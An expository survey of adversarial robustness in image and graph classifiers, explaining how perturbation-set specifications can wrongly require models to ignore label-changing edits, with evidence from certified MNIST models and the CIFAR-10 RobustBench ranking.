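# Specifying which input changes a model's behavior should ignore

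## What it means to say a model should ignore a change

A machine learning model is robust if it gives the same answer when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. A classifier that recognizes a panda in a photograph should still recognize it after someone brightens a few pixels, and a language model that answers a question correctly should still do so when the question contains a typo. Research on robustness grew quickly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that image classifiers fail on pictures that a person can hardly tell apart from ones the classifiers get right. Researchers have since developed attacks, training methods and mathematical proofs based on this idea. All of these require someone to specify beforehand which changes the model should ignore, and that specification can be wrong.

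Researchers usually specify which changes a model should ignore by assigning each input x a set S(x) of altered versions, called the *perturbation set*, and requiring the same answer on all of them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a central paper on training robust image classifiers, treats choosing this set as the first step towards any guarantee. Mathematically, S(x) can be any set of inputs, such as all images within some distance of x, all sentences that differ from x by a few synonyms, or all prompts that contain the same question in a different layout.

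Judging the model's answers also requires a *reference label*, the answer that counts as correct for an input, usually because a group of people give it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls the source of these labels the labeling oracle. The oracle is a function O that gives every possible input a label, or a "garbage" value where people would see nothing to label. O therefore has a value on the altered inputs too, even though most experiments don't ask people to label them.

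### Two ways of counting errors

Write f(z) for the model's answer on an altered input z. The ordinary *robust error* is the share of inputs x for which

$$f(z) \neq O(x) \quad \text{for some } z \in S(x),$$

that is, for which some member of the set makes the model depart from the original label. The *true error* is the share for which

$$f(z) \neq O(z) \quad \text{for some } z \in S(x),$$

so it compares the model with the reference label of the changed input. The formulas differ by one letter. The literature has several names for the pair: Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, speak of "constant-in-the-ball" and "exact-in-the-ball" risk, and Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, of stability loss and true label loss.

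A *valid perturbation* is a change that leaves the reference label the same. If S(x) contains only valid perturbations, then O(z) equals O(x) for every z in S(x), and the two counts agree for every model. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this assumption "truth proximity" and note that it does not hold in general. One invalid perturbation is enough to break the agreement. If the correct label changes at z, any answer there differs from the old label or the new one, so every model fails at least one of the two counts at x.

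For example, consider a model that classifies whether a dial reads above 50. When the input is 47, the reference label is "no". The specification allows changes of up to 5 in either direction, so S(47) is every reading from 42 to 52. That set contains 51, where the correct output is "yes", so a model that satisfies the specification must incorrectly output "no" at 51.

| The model says "yes" for readings | Answer at 49 | Answer at 51 | Robust error at 47 | True error at 47 |
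|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 50 (a perfect reader) | no | yes | counts as an error | none |
| over 52.5 | no | no | none | counts as an error |
| over 48 | yes | yes | counts as an error | counts as an error |

The model that switches at 48 is *over-sensitive* because it gives different answers for 47 and 49, which have the same correct answer. The model that switches at 52.5 is *over-invariant* because it gives the same answer for 47 and 51, which have different correct answers. The perfect reader has neither fault, but robust error still penalizes it.

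Gourdeau and colleagues show that the same problem arises with parity functions, which report whether the sum of certain bits in a string is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct answer, so if one bit may be flipped, even the perfect classifier has a robust error of 100%. Robust error and true error diverge further as the set of allowed changes grows. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that when the set covers the whole input space, a model that always gives the same answer has the lowest robust error, even though the perfect classifier still has the lowest true error.

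People still use robust error because they can compute it. It needs the label of x, which comes with the dataset. True error needs labels for the altered inputs, so *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls it typically not measurable. Robust error assumes that the inputs in S(x) keep the label of x, so people don't have to label them.

It can also fail without the failure showing up in the test results. Suppose the test data for the dial include no readings between 47 and 58. The model that switches at 52.5 then has a robust error of zero, because readings up to 47 reach at most 52 after the allowed change, and readings from 58 upward never drop below 53. The model still misreads 51. Tramèr and colleagues give much the same explanation for how over-invariant models can do well on standard benchmarks. The data cover only part of the space that people could label, and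 the mistakes fall outside that part.

### Pixel norms, adversarial training and certificates

For images, the set S(x) nearly always comes from a *pixel norm*, which measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. Given a norm and a budget ε, S(x) is the "ball" of all images within ε of the original. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows every pixel to change at once by up to a tenth of the full range.

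For such a ball to be right at every budget, every input that shares x's label would have to lie closer to x than any input that doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance that breaks this rule misaligned. Plain distance on the dial is misaligned because 51 is closer to 47 than 20 is, even though 20 has the same label as 47 and 51 doesn't. A budget of 5 includes 51, while a budget of 3 excludes it but places no requirement on the model at 20. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a properly aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label a new input by copying the label of its nearest labeled neighbor. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) argues for a more modest repair, a measure of robustness that adapts to the local data. On the dial, that would mean a large budget at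 20 and a very small one at 49.

*Adversarial training* means training a model on the worst changes that a search can find inside the perturbation set. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes it as two nested problems. The inner one searches for the altered input on which the model currently does worst, and the outer one adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss in that worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes the aim as a two-player game between model and adversary. The altered input keeps the original's label throughout. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the procedure fast enough to be practical and compared it to asking for labels on new points, with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" in place of the human. If a model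 already read the dial perfectly, the search at 47 would find a reading such as 51, and training would teach the model to give 51 the wrong label, "no", copied from 47.

A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that a model's answer is the same for every input in a stated perturbation set. It rules out every attack inside the set, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) covers one method, which is to build the network with a known limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input. Suppose no class score can move by more than L times the size of the change, and the winning score leads the runner-up by m. The lead shrinks by at most 2L for each unit of change, so no change smaller than m/(2L) can overturn the answer. This calculation does not use the reference label of the altered input. Balcan and colleagues observe that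 a constant function is always certifiably robust, and Tramèr and colleagues found a certified digit classifier that gives the same answer despite changes people notice.

### Where the small-pixel convention came from

For each image, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that made the network output a chosen wrong label, rather than fixing a perturbation set in advance. The altered images were hard to tell from the originals. Across 64 examples for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The result surprised them because they assumed, and stated outright, that a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object an image shows. Later in the paper they say only that imperceptibly tiny changes "do not normally" alter the class. Both versions are hard to dispute for changes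 of that size.

Goodfellow and colleagues moved to a fixed budget, which they justified by the limited precision of digital images. These often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. If the classes are well separated and every pixel changes by less than the sensor or file format can record, a classifier has no good reason to respond differently. This argument favors the L-infinity norm because that norm caps the change to each pixel separately. The norm also fits their explanation of why such small changes cause errors. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε.

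On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, their demonstration used a budget of 0.007, roughly the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network rescales it. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, they used 0.25, which is more than sixty times 1/255 and needed a different justification. They explain in a footnote that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope when each pixel moves by up to a quarter of the scale in either direction, and people can easily read the resulting digits.

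So the same paper contains two standards. One requires that nobody could detect the change, while the other allows a visible change as long as people still read the same digit. The second is a claim about reference labels, and being able to read the images one attack produces doesn't show that every other image inside a ball of radius 0.25 keeps its label. Still, the results were striking enough to set a pattern for later work. A network trained without adversarial training got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, and a network of the same kind trained with it got 17.9% wrong.

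The convention is attractive because a norm is quick to compute and a search algorithm can work against it directly, neither of which is true of a panel of human judges. It is still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces its topic as pairs of inputs that look identical to the human eye, then restates this "mathematically speaking" as pairs whose difference has a very small norm.

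### What the set is supposed to describe

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned the purpose of this research in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found essentially the same rules in more than fifty papers on defenses: the attacker receives a random example from the data and may add a change of norm up to ε. Many of those papers cited security as the reason. Goodfellow, who co-authored this paper and both earlier ones, had intended the norm-based version as an easily scored toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions were essentially optimizing the score directly and did not seem to carry over.

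They object that the norm let people define the set of changes without saying what it represents. The set could represent changes an attacker can make, changes people cannot see, or changes that are irrelevant to the task.

The norm ball describes real attackers poorly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need a change that no human could detect, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, because viewers who want to see the match will accept visible changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, and many of the defenses made this easier by raising the error rate on such images.

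The ball also poorly matches the set of changes people cannot see. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer, but for most images it is a large change in any of these norms. Images at the same L2 distance from an original can also range from nearly indistinguishable from it to obviously different.

Gilmer and colleagues ran a small experiment on the MNIST defense from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which was then the strongest available and unbroken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two steps from any ink, leaving the digit untouched, and the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, with a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model. This is over-sensitivity on a large scale. A bigger budget would not fix it, because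 the altered images are so far from the originals that a ball large enough to include them would also include images of other digits.

On the dial, the three purposes give three different sets of changes to ignore. If the task is to report what the dial shows, the irrelevant changes from 47 include every reading up to 50, as well as changes to the paint on the casing and the light in the room. A person might not notice a movement of half a unit, which is harmless at 47 but crosses the line from 49.8. An attacker might be able to push the needle by 5, which raises the question of which label should be the reference. A user who wants to know the real pressure in a tank needs the answer "no" at 51 if the needle started at 47. Diochnos and colleagues call this the corrupted-instance view, in which the goal is to predict the original's label from a damaged copy. Robust error is then the right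 measure, and the specification is correct. It may still be impossible to satisfy, because a needle at 51 could equally have started at 53, when the answer should be "yes".

Goodfellow partly disagreed in a footnote, saying that work on small-norm changes can be useful basic research if it reveals how deep networks work. That defense doesn't require real attackers to be limited to small-norm changes, but it leaves open how far results about those changes apply to other changes.

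For data other than images, there is often no suitable norm for defining which changes a model should ignore. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) warned that a norm constraint might not be enough to keep labels fixed for such data. Work on language models tends to define these changes by the task instead. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) requires a model to give consistent outputs under "task-preserving" transformations, such as a paraphrase of the question, and proves that enforcing this brings the model closer to an ideal model that is itself consistent. Its theorems take the transformations as given, so someone still has to decide whether a particular paraphrase asks the same question.

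## A digit classifier certified to ignore changes that people notice

By 2020, MNIST was the only image collection on which researchers had trained models to withstand large pixel changes. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) certified one such model by proving that it gives at least 87% of the test digits their original label even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues then altered images within that limit so that people read them as a different digit, and the model nearly always kept its original answer.

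The proof uses interval arithmetic to compute the range of values each unit in the next layer may take from the range each pixel may take. If a layer's inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, and the layer multiplies them by weights W and adds b, its outputs have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Repeating this through the network gives a lower limit on the lead of the labeled digit's score over each other digit's score. If all these limits are above zero, the network assigns the labeled digit to every image in the ball. Zhang and colleagues combined this quick calculation with a tighter one during training. This left 12.06% of test images without a proof at a budget of 0.4 and 7.02% at 0.3.

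A budget of 0.4 is large for such images. A fully inked pixel can fade from 1 to 0.6 and an empty one can rise from 0 to 0.4, which leaves a difference of only 0.2. With a budget of 0.5, every digit could turn into the same uniform gray square.

### Turning one digit into another

The method for making the images comes from *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by the same five researchers. If the starting image is an 8, the algorithm tries rotating the training images of all other digits by up to 20 degrees, shifting them by up to 6 pixels (the images are 28 pixels wide), shearing them by up to 20% and resizing them by up to 50%. A slightly tilted 3 is still a 3, so these variants should keep their labels. The algorithm then picks the variant closest to the 8.

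Copying that variant outright would change more pixels than necessary. For the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, the algorithm marks the pixels that differ by more than half the scale and sorts them into clusters. It then applies every combination of clusters to the 8 and uses a generative model to score how much each result looks like a real 3. In the illustrated example, only one of three clusters matters. Trimming halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful images differ from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels. The simpler L-infinity version chooses a target digit that suits the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves each pixel towards the target as far as the budget allows.

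The algorithm doesn't use any classifier, because human labels are expensive and Tramèr and colleagues wanted one set of images that they could show to people once and then run through every model. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people labeled the results. Each saw 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An altered image counted as changed if at least 70% of its viewers agreed on a new digit. The labelers were reliable, with unanimous agreement on 98 of 100 unaltered digits and more than 90% agreement on the other two.

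| How the images were made | Share that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|
| L0 method | 55% |
| L-infinity method, budget 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, L-infinity budget 0.3 | 26% |
| L-infinity method, budget 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, L-infinity budget 0.4 | 88% |

The 55% and 21% may be too high. Tramèr and colleagues report that 55 of 100 L0 images changed label, 34 kept it and 18 produced no agreement, a total of 107. Jacobsen and colleagues report 48, 34 and 18 under the same rule, and count 14 changed images for L-infinity at 0.3, although their table also lists 55% and 21%. The higher figures would fit a looser rule that accepts the most common answer, which both studies used to choose the images for testing models. Either way, the automatic search misses many possible label changes. At 0.4 it changed the label of 37% of its digits, while a person with an editor changed the label of 88%.

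### The certified model's answers

Tramèr and colleagues ran the certified model on all 100 automatically altered images at 0.4, including those that people still read as the original digit. It gave the original label on 96%, which is consistent with the proof. It matched people's labels on only 63% of these images (the paper's introduction says 60%) and on 12% of the hand-made ones, about what random guessing among ten digits would give.

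A model that never changed its answer would get these same scores. People read 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones as new digits, so the original label was still right for the other 63% and 12%. The proof was correct, but the specification wrongly required the model to keep the original label on images that now showed another digit.

The hand-made images show that a model reading every image as people do would have to change its answer somewhere in the ball around 88% of those digits. If the 50 digits are typical of the test set, such a model's certified accuracy at 0.4 could not exceed about 12%. A certified accuracy of 87% is therefore strong evidence that a model is over-invariant.

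On the corrupted-instance view, 96% would be the score that counts, but the benchmark's task is to name the digit in the picture.

Jacobsen and colleagues show how such a stable classifier can be so wrong. Suppose it first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with the cutoff at 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding erases nearly any change smaller than 0.5. Someone can then turn a 1 into a 4 by adding the missing strokes at a brightness just below the cutoff. People see a 4, but the rounded image is the same as before.

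A published defense called Binary-ABS, which rounds its input in this way, had a measured robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4. On the altered images that people read as new digits, it gave the new digit only 8% of the time. The 60% figure gives no sign of this failure, although the two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first covers ordinary test digits under attack and the second covers only images whose label changed.

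### Robust training and agreement with people

Tramèr and colleagues compared several defended models with an undefended one on the images that people now labeled differently. The table shows the share of these images to which each model gave the new label.

| Model | L0 images | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
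| Adversarial training, L2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended model did best in every column. Some of the images go beyond the changes a given defense was built for, so a low score on them doesn't violate that defense's guarantee. The samples are also small. Only about 21 images changed label at 0.3, so 33% is about 7 images.

The gap between defended and undefended models also depends on which undefended model is used. In the earlier study, Jacobsen and colleagues used one that matched people on 54% of the L0 images, slightly below two of the defended models, and on none of the L-infinity images. The defended models' L0 scores were the same in both studies, so the large gap in the later study comes from a better undefended model.

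For a cleaner comparison, Tramèr and colleagues trained models of the same design, varying only the L-infinity training budget from 0 to 0.4. They found that agreement with people fell as the budget rose. Even budgets below 0.1 made a model more over-invariant than an undefended one. The harm also extended to larger changes than the protection did. A model trained at 0.2 withstood only 6% of ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended model on altered digits at 0.3 and above.

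In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with their own network and the 100 hand-made images that Tramèr's group released. Adversarial training raised accuracy under ordinary attack from 0% to 88.9%, while agreement with people on the hand-made images fell from 80.0% to 57.9%.

### Why every radius leaves an error

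A smaller budget would exclude many of these images but, as on the dial, would leave the model free to fail on harmless changes beyond it. For an image x with label y, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people read another digit:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

Here O gives the reference label and ⊥ is the garbage value. Suppose x is an 8 and the nearest image that people read differently is a 3. The same 8 shifted sideways by a few pixels can be further from x than the 3 is.

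If the budget is below ε*(x), the shifted 8 lies outside the ball and the model may misclassify it, which is over-sensitivity. If the budget is ε*(x) or more, the 3 lies inside the ball and a model that satisfies the specification must classify it as an 8, which is over-invariance. The threshold also differs between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, which makes it hard to choose one budget for the whole dataset.

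Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a perfect nearest-neighbor classifier would need only one labeled example of each class, so ten images would be enough for MNIST. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, you can define an aligned distance as 0 between two inputs that get the same label and 1 between two that don't.

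So nobody can expect to find an aligned distance first and then use it to train the classifier. The lemma still allows useful approximations, including distances learned from human judgments. It also allows valid certificates, which only need a ball small enough that the label doesn't change inside it.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise the opposite problem, that certificates leave out many changes an attacker could make. Certificates for pixel norms are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts, and a certificate in one norm may give little protection in another. For an image with d pixels, an L2 certificate of radius r covers all L-infinity changes only up to r/√d. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and √784 is 28, so an L2 radius of 2.8 covers all L-infinity changes up to only 0.1. Users also can't learn much from the radius alone, because a ball of radius 2 might contain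 the whole dataset or no other natural example. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection improves security but worry that users will mistake it for complete protection.

Both criticisms apply to the digit certificate. It doesn't cover an 8 moved one pixel sideways but does cover a 3 drawn faintly over the 8.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal the fault

The certified model and the adversarially trained ones all classify ordinary digits well. Jacobsen and colleagues use an artificial task to show how a classifier can score almost perfectly on a test and still make both kinds of error. Points lie on one of two spheres around the same center, with radii 1 and 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. The classifier has to tell the spheres apart by each point's distance from the center, but it ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. Those ten usually contribute little to the distance, so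 it gets almost every test point right.

If only the ignored coordinates of a point on the inner sphere are increased until it reaches the outer sphere, the correct answer changes but the classifier's doesn't. If some of the length of a point on the outer sphere is moved into the ignored coordinates, keeping the total at 1.3, the correct answer stays the same but the classifier's changes to "inner". The classifier is therefore over-invariant when tested from the inner sphere and over-sensitive when tested from the outer one. An ordinary robustness test that started only from inner points would detect no errors.

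MNIST leaves plenty of room for such errors because its classes are far apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between training images of different digits and found a minimum of 0.737. Balls of radius 0.3 around images of different digits therefore never overlap, so a model can keep one answer throughout each ball and still classify every training image correctly. Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are separated like this, some classifier is both accurate and robust, and they conclude that the two goals don't inherently conflict.

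That conclusion holds under their definition of robustness, which keeps the original label throughout the ball. They took 0.1 as the typical budget for MNIST, and the images that people relabeled needed larger changes. At 0.3, the separation between dataset images no longer shows that the original labels stay correct, because people read about a quarter of the hand-made images as different digits. Those images lie in the gaps between the dataset's digits. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain them, since its digits are centered, straightened and close to pure black and white.

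Empty gaps explain how an over-invariant model can fit the training data, but not why it also does well on new test digits. It can do so only if the data contain features that predict the label and survive large changes, but that people don't use to decide which digit they see. Tramèr and colleagues call these *overly robust features*. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than one half. This count shouldn't help much in telling whether a drawing is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, even under changes of 0.4.

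They also build a small mathematical model of how such features arise. Each input belongs to one of two classes, written z = +1 or z = −1. Its first feature, x₁, equals z/2, and its sign determines the correct label. The second feature, x₂, is also +1 or −1, and equals z with probability

$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{2}.$$

In the real world, k is large. If k is 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But people who assemble a dataset throw out odd examples, which in the model lowers k to just above 1. If k is 1.02, x₂ matches the class about 99% of the time.

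A classifier that looks only at the sign of x₂ then scores about 99% on the dataset. Changing its answer requires moving x₂ by at least 1, so its robust accuracy is also about 99% for L-infinity changes up to 0.99. But a change just over 0.5 reverses the sign of x₁ and so changes the true label. At a budget of 0.99, an adversary can therefore always change the true label without changing the classifier's answer, which makes worst-case agreement with the true label zero.

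The same cleaned data can also produce over-sensitivity. The full model has many more features, each weakly related to the class. The classifier with the best ordinary accuracy uses all of them, so small coordinated shifts across them add up to a wrong answer. Standard training can therefore make a classifier too sensitive on the same dataset where robust training can make it not sensitive enough.

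### Training against both kinds of error

If overly robust features cause the problem, training could vary them so that the model stops relying on them. Tramèr and colleagues tried this with data augmentation. During training, an adversary rotated and shifted each digit slightly, then added the worst pixel change it could find within the budget. The resulting models agreed with people more often on the altered images at 0.4. High robust accuracy also became harder to reach as the budget grew, which is desirable if some of the images in the ball really show other digits.

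The fix was partial, since models trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended model did. The test conditions were also favorable to the fix, because the training adversary used the same kinds of rotation and shift as the algorithm that made the test images.

Rauter and colleagues trained directly on altered digits. They generated 500 with the published algorithm and asked ten people to label them. A model trained on these and ordinary adversarial examples was 79% accurate under ordinary attack and matched people's labels on 71% of the hand-made images. The best models trained for a single purpose scored higher on their respective measures (88.9% and 80.0%), but no other model in the study did as well on both.

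The human labels were essential. When Rauter's group instead gave the undefended model the labels that the algorithm had assigned, its accuracy on ordinary digits dropped from 99.9% to 7.9%. Someone therefore had to look at the altered images, a step that a norm ball was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether the problem is limited to MNIST

MNIST is a toy dataset, and Tramèr and colleagues concede that it can be a poor choice for studying attacks. They chose it because testing whether a model is too robust requires one that is already robust to large changes, and no other vision task had such models. Researchers also still use MNIST to measure progress. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls certified accuracy the primary metric in work on certified training and includes MNIST among its three datasets. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based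 Certified Training* (2026) compares methods on MNIST at 0.3 and finds their results so similar that the benchmark has probably reached its limit. If the hand-made images at 0.3 are typical, a model that read digits as people do could reach a certified accuracy of only about 74%, but Zhang's group had already reached 93% in 2019.

For a test on graphs, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, generated artificial networks whose nodes belong to two classes and link mostly to others of their own class. The usual perturbation set lets an attacker add or remove a limited number of links. Because the researchers had written the rules that generate the data, they could compute the reference label, which is each node's most likely class, after every change.

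In one setting, where the attacker could change as many links as a node already had, the allowed changes included one that altered the correct class for at least 60% of nodes. For one standard model, 30.3% of the measured robustness lay beyond the point where the correct answer had changed. With a stronger attack, the share fell to 11.4%. Gosch and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears once the specification follows the reference label. If a model must keep its answer only while the most likely class stays the same, and must change it when that class changes, the most accurate possible classifier meets both requirements.

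The evidence for natural photographs is less direct. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) completely changed the visible content of ImageNet pictures without changing a network's scores for any of the 1,000 classes. They set no limit on the size of the change and used ordinarily trained networks, so a badly chosen budget can't be the only cause of over-invariance.

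Pixel norms are also a poor guide to which changes people notice in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports an experiment in which people viewed photographs altered with the help of adversarially trained networks. At an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer named the original category, although changes of that size are well below the usual distance between two natural images. A model certified on such photographs at 30 would therefore have the same fault as the digit classifier. The networks used to make the changes were trained at a budget of only 3, so the experiment doesn't show that they were over-invariant themselves. Later work on the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark found that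 much smaller budgets can also admit invalid images.

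## The CIFAR-10 robustness ranking and images that no longer fit their labels

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 color photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Researchers train models on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. In the standard robustness test, the perturbation set contains every version of a test image in which each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by at most 8. This L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 3% of the range, is less than a twelfth of the budget for the certified digit classifier. The choice of 8 is based mostly on precedent. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, uses 8 because earlier work did, but lowers it to 3 for one grayscale dataset to avoid accidentally changing the images' true labels.

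### How the ranking works

Researchers who test their own defenses often overestimate them, because a weak attack misses changes that a stronger one would find. To get comparable figures, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking that tests every model with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Three of the attacks use the model's gradients to decide how to change each pixel, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still gives it the original label under all four attacks.

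Croce and colleagues exclude models that use randomness or run an optimization while classifying, because these features often make harmful changes harder to find without making a model more robust. They also accept results from attacks designed for a particular model, and rank each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for it.

In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench was still a 2024 model with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and no entry was newer. A modified version of that model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls it the most robust. But an attack adapted to the modification lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, so the original ranks higher if adapted attacks count. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, also ranks the original first.

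An ordinarily trained network in the ranking labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and 0% under attack. The entry from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* labels 44.04% correctly under attack. None of these figures is a proven guarantee. The group that certified the digit classifier also has an entry, and its proven accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 32.24%.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

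The top model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who wanted to know why such a simple test remained unsolved after a decade of work. They first asked whether earlier models were just too small or had too little data. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

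$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. For perfectly realistic images, the fit gave α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. These exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly, and doubling the number of parameters shrinks the first term by only about 15%.

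Bartoldson's group converted predicted loss, L, into predicted accuracy using a straight line fitted to their trained models: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L. With an unlimited network and unlimited perfect data, L is 0.48, so the predicted accuracy is 0.898, the ceiling near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

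This ceiling is a long extrapolation, since the best model they trained reached about 74%. It also depends on the details of the fit. A second formula they tried has E = 0.52, for which the same line gives about 87%. With images only as realistic as those from one of their best generators, E is 0.56 and the line gives about 84%. The formula was of more practical use in finding an efficient balance between network size and data. The resulting model, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training samples, scored three percentage points higher than the earlier model whose training method they had used.

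A positive E means that some errors would never go away, but it could have more than one cause. This type of network might lack something that people have, or some of the altered images might no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the images to find out.

### Labeling the images that the model got wrong

The model got 2,629 of the 10,000 images wrong, for a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three members of the research team labeled the altered versions of all 2,629 in a web browser, working in batches of 100 at home or in the office over several days. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered version. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, was a fourth rater for the altered versions.

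People often guessed correctly with little confidence, so the team didn't count every correct answer as proof that the object was still visible. They called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not.

The 727 invalid images are either *deceptive* or *ambiguous*. In a deceptive image, the change has created a recognizable object of another class, and the model and a majority of the people give the same wrong answer. The published examples include a cat that looks like a bird and a horse that looks like a dog, although the unaltered pictures have no bird or dog features. About 284 of the images (39%) are deceptive. The other 443 or so are ambiguous, meaning they show no clear object.

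Robust error counts a model's answer on a deceptive image as a mistake, even though the answer matches the image's new reference label. For an ambiguous image, the reference label is the garbage value, so none of the ten answers is right. The CIFAR-10 ranking penalizes a model for changing its answer along with people, whereas the certified digit classifier's mistake was to keep its answer when people changed theirs.

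The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse altered by the weaker, ten-step attack they used in adversarial training. The altered picture could pass for a horse or a dog, but its training label is still "horse".

### The scores without the invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. To estimate human accuracy, they assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, then add the number of remaining images that the average rater got right. Their percentages imply that the average rater got 1,675 of those 2,629 images right, including about 1,574 of the 1,902 valid ones.

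| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 images left after removing 727 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7,371 / 10,000 = 73.71% | 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46% | (7,371 + 1,574) / 9,273 = 96.46% |
| Gap | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

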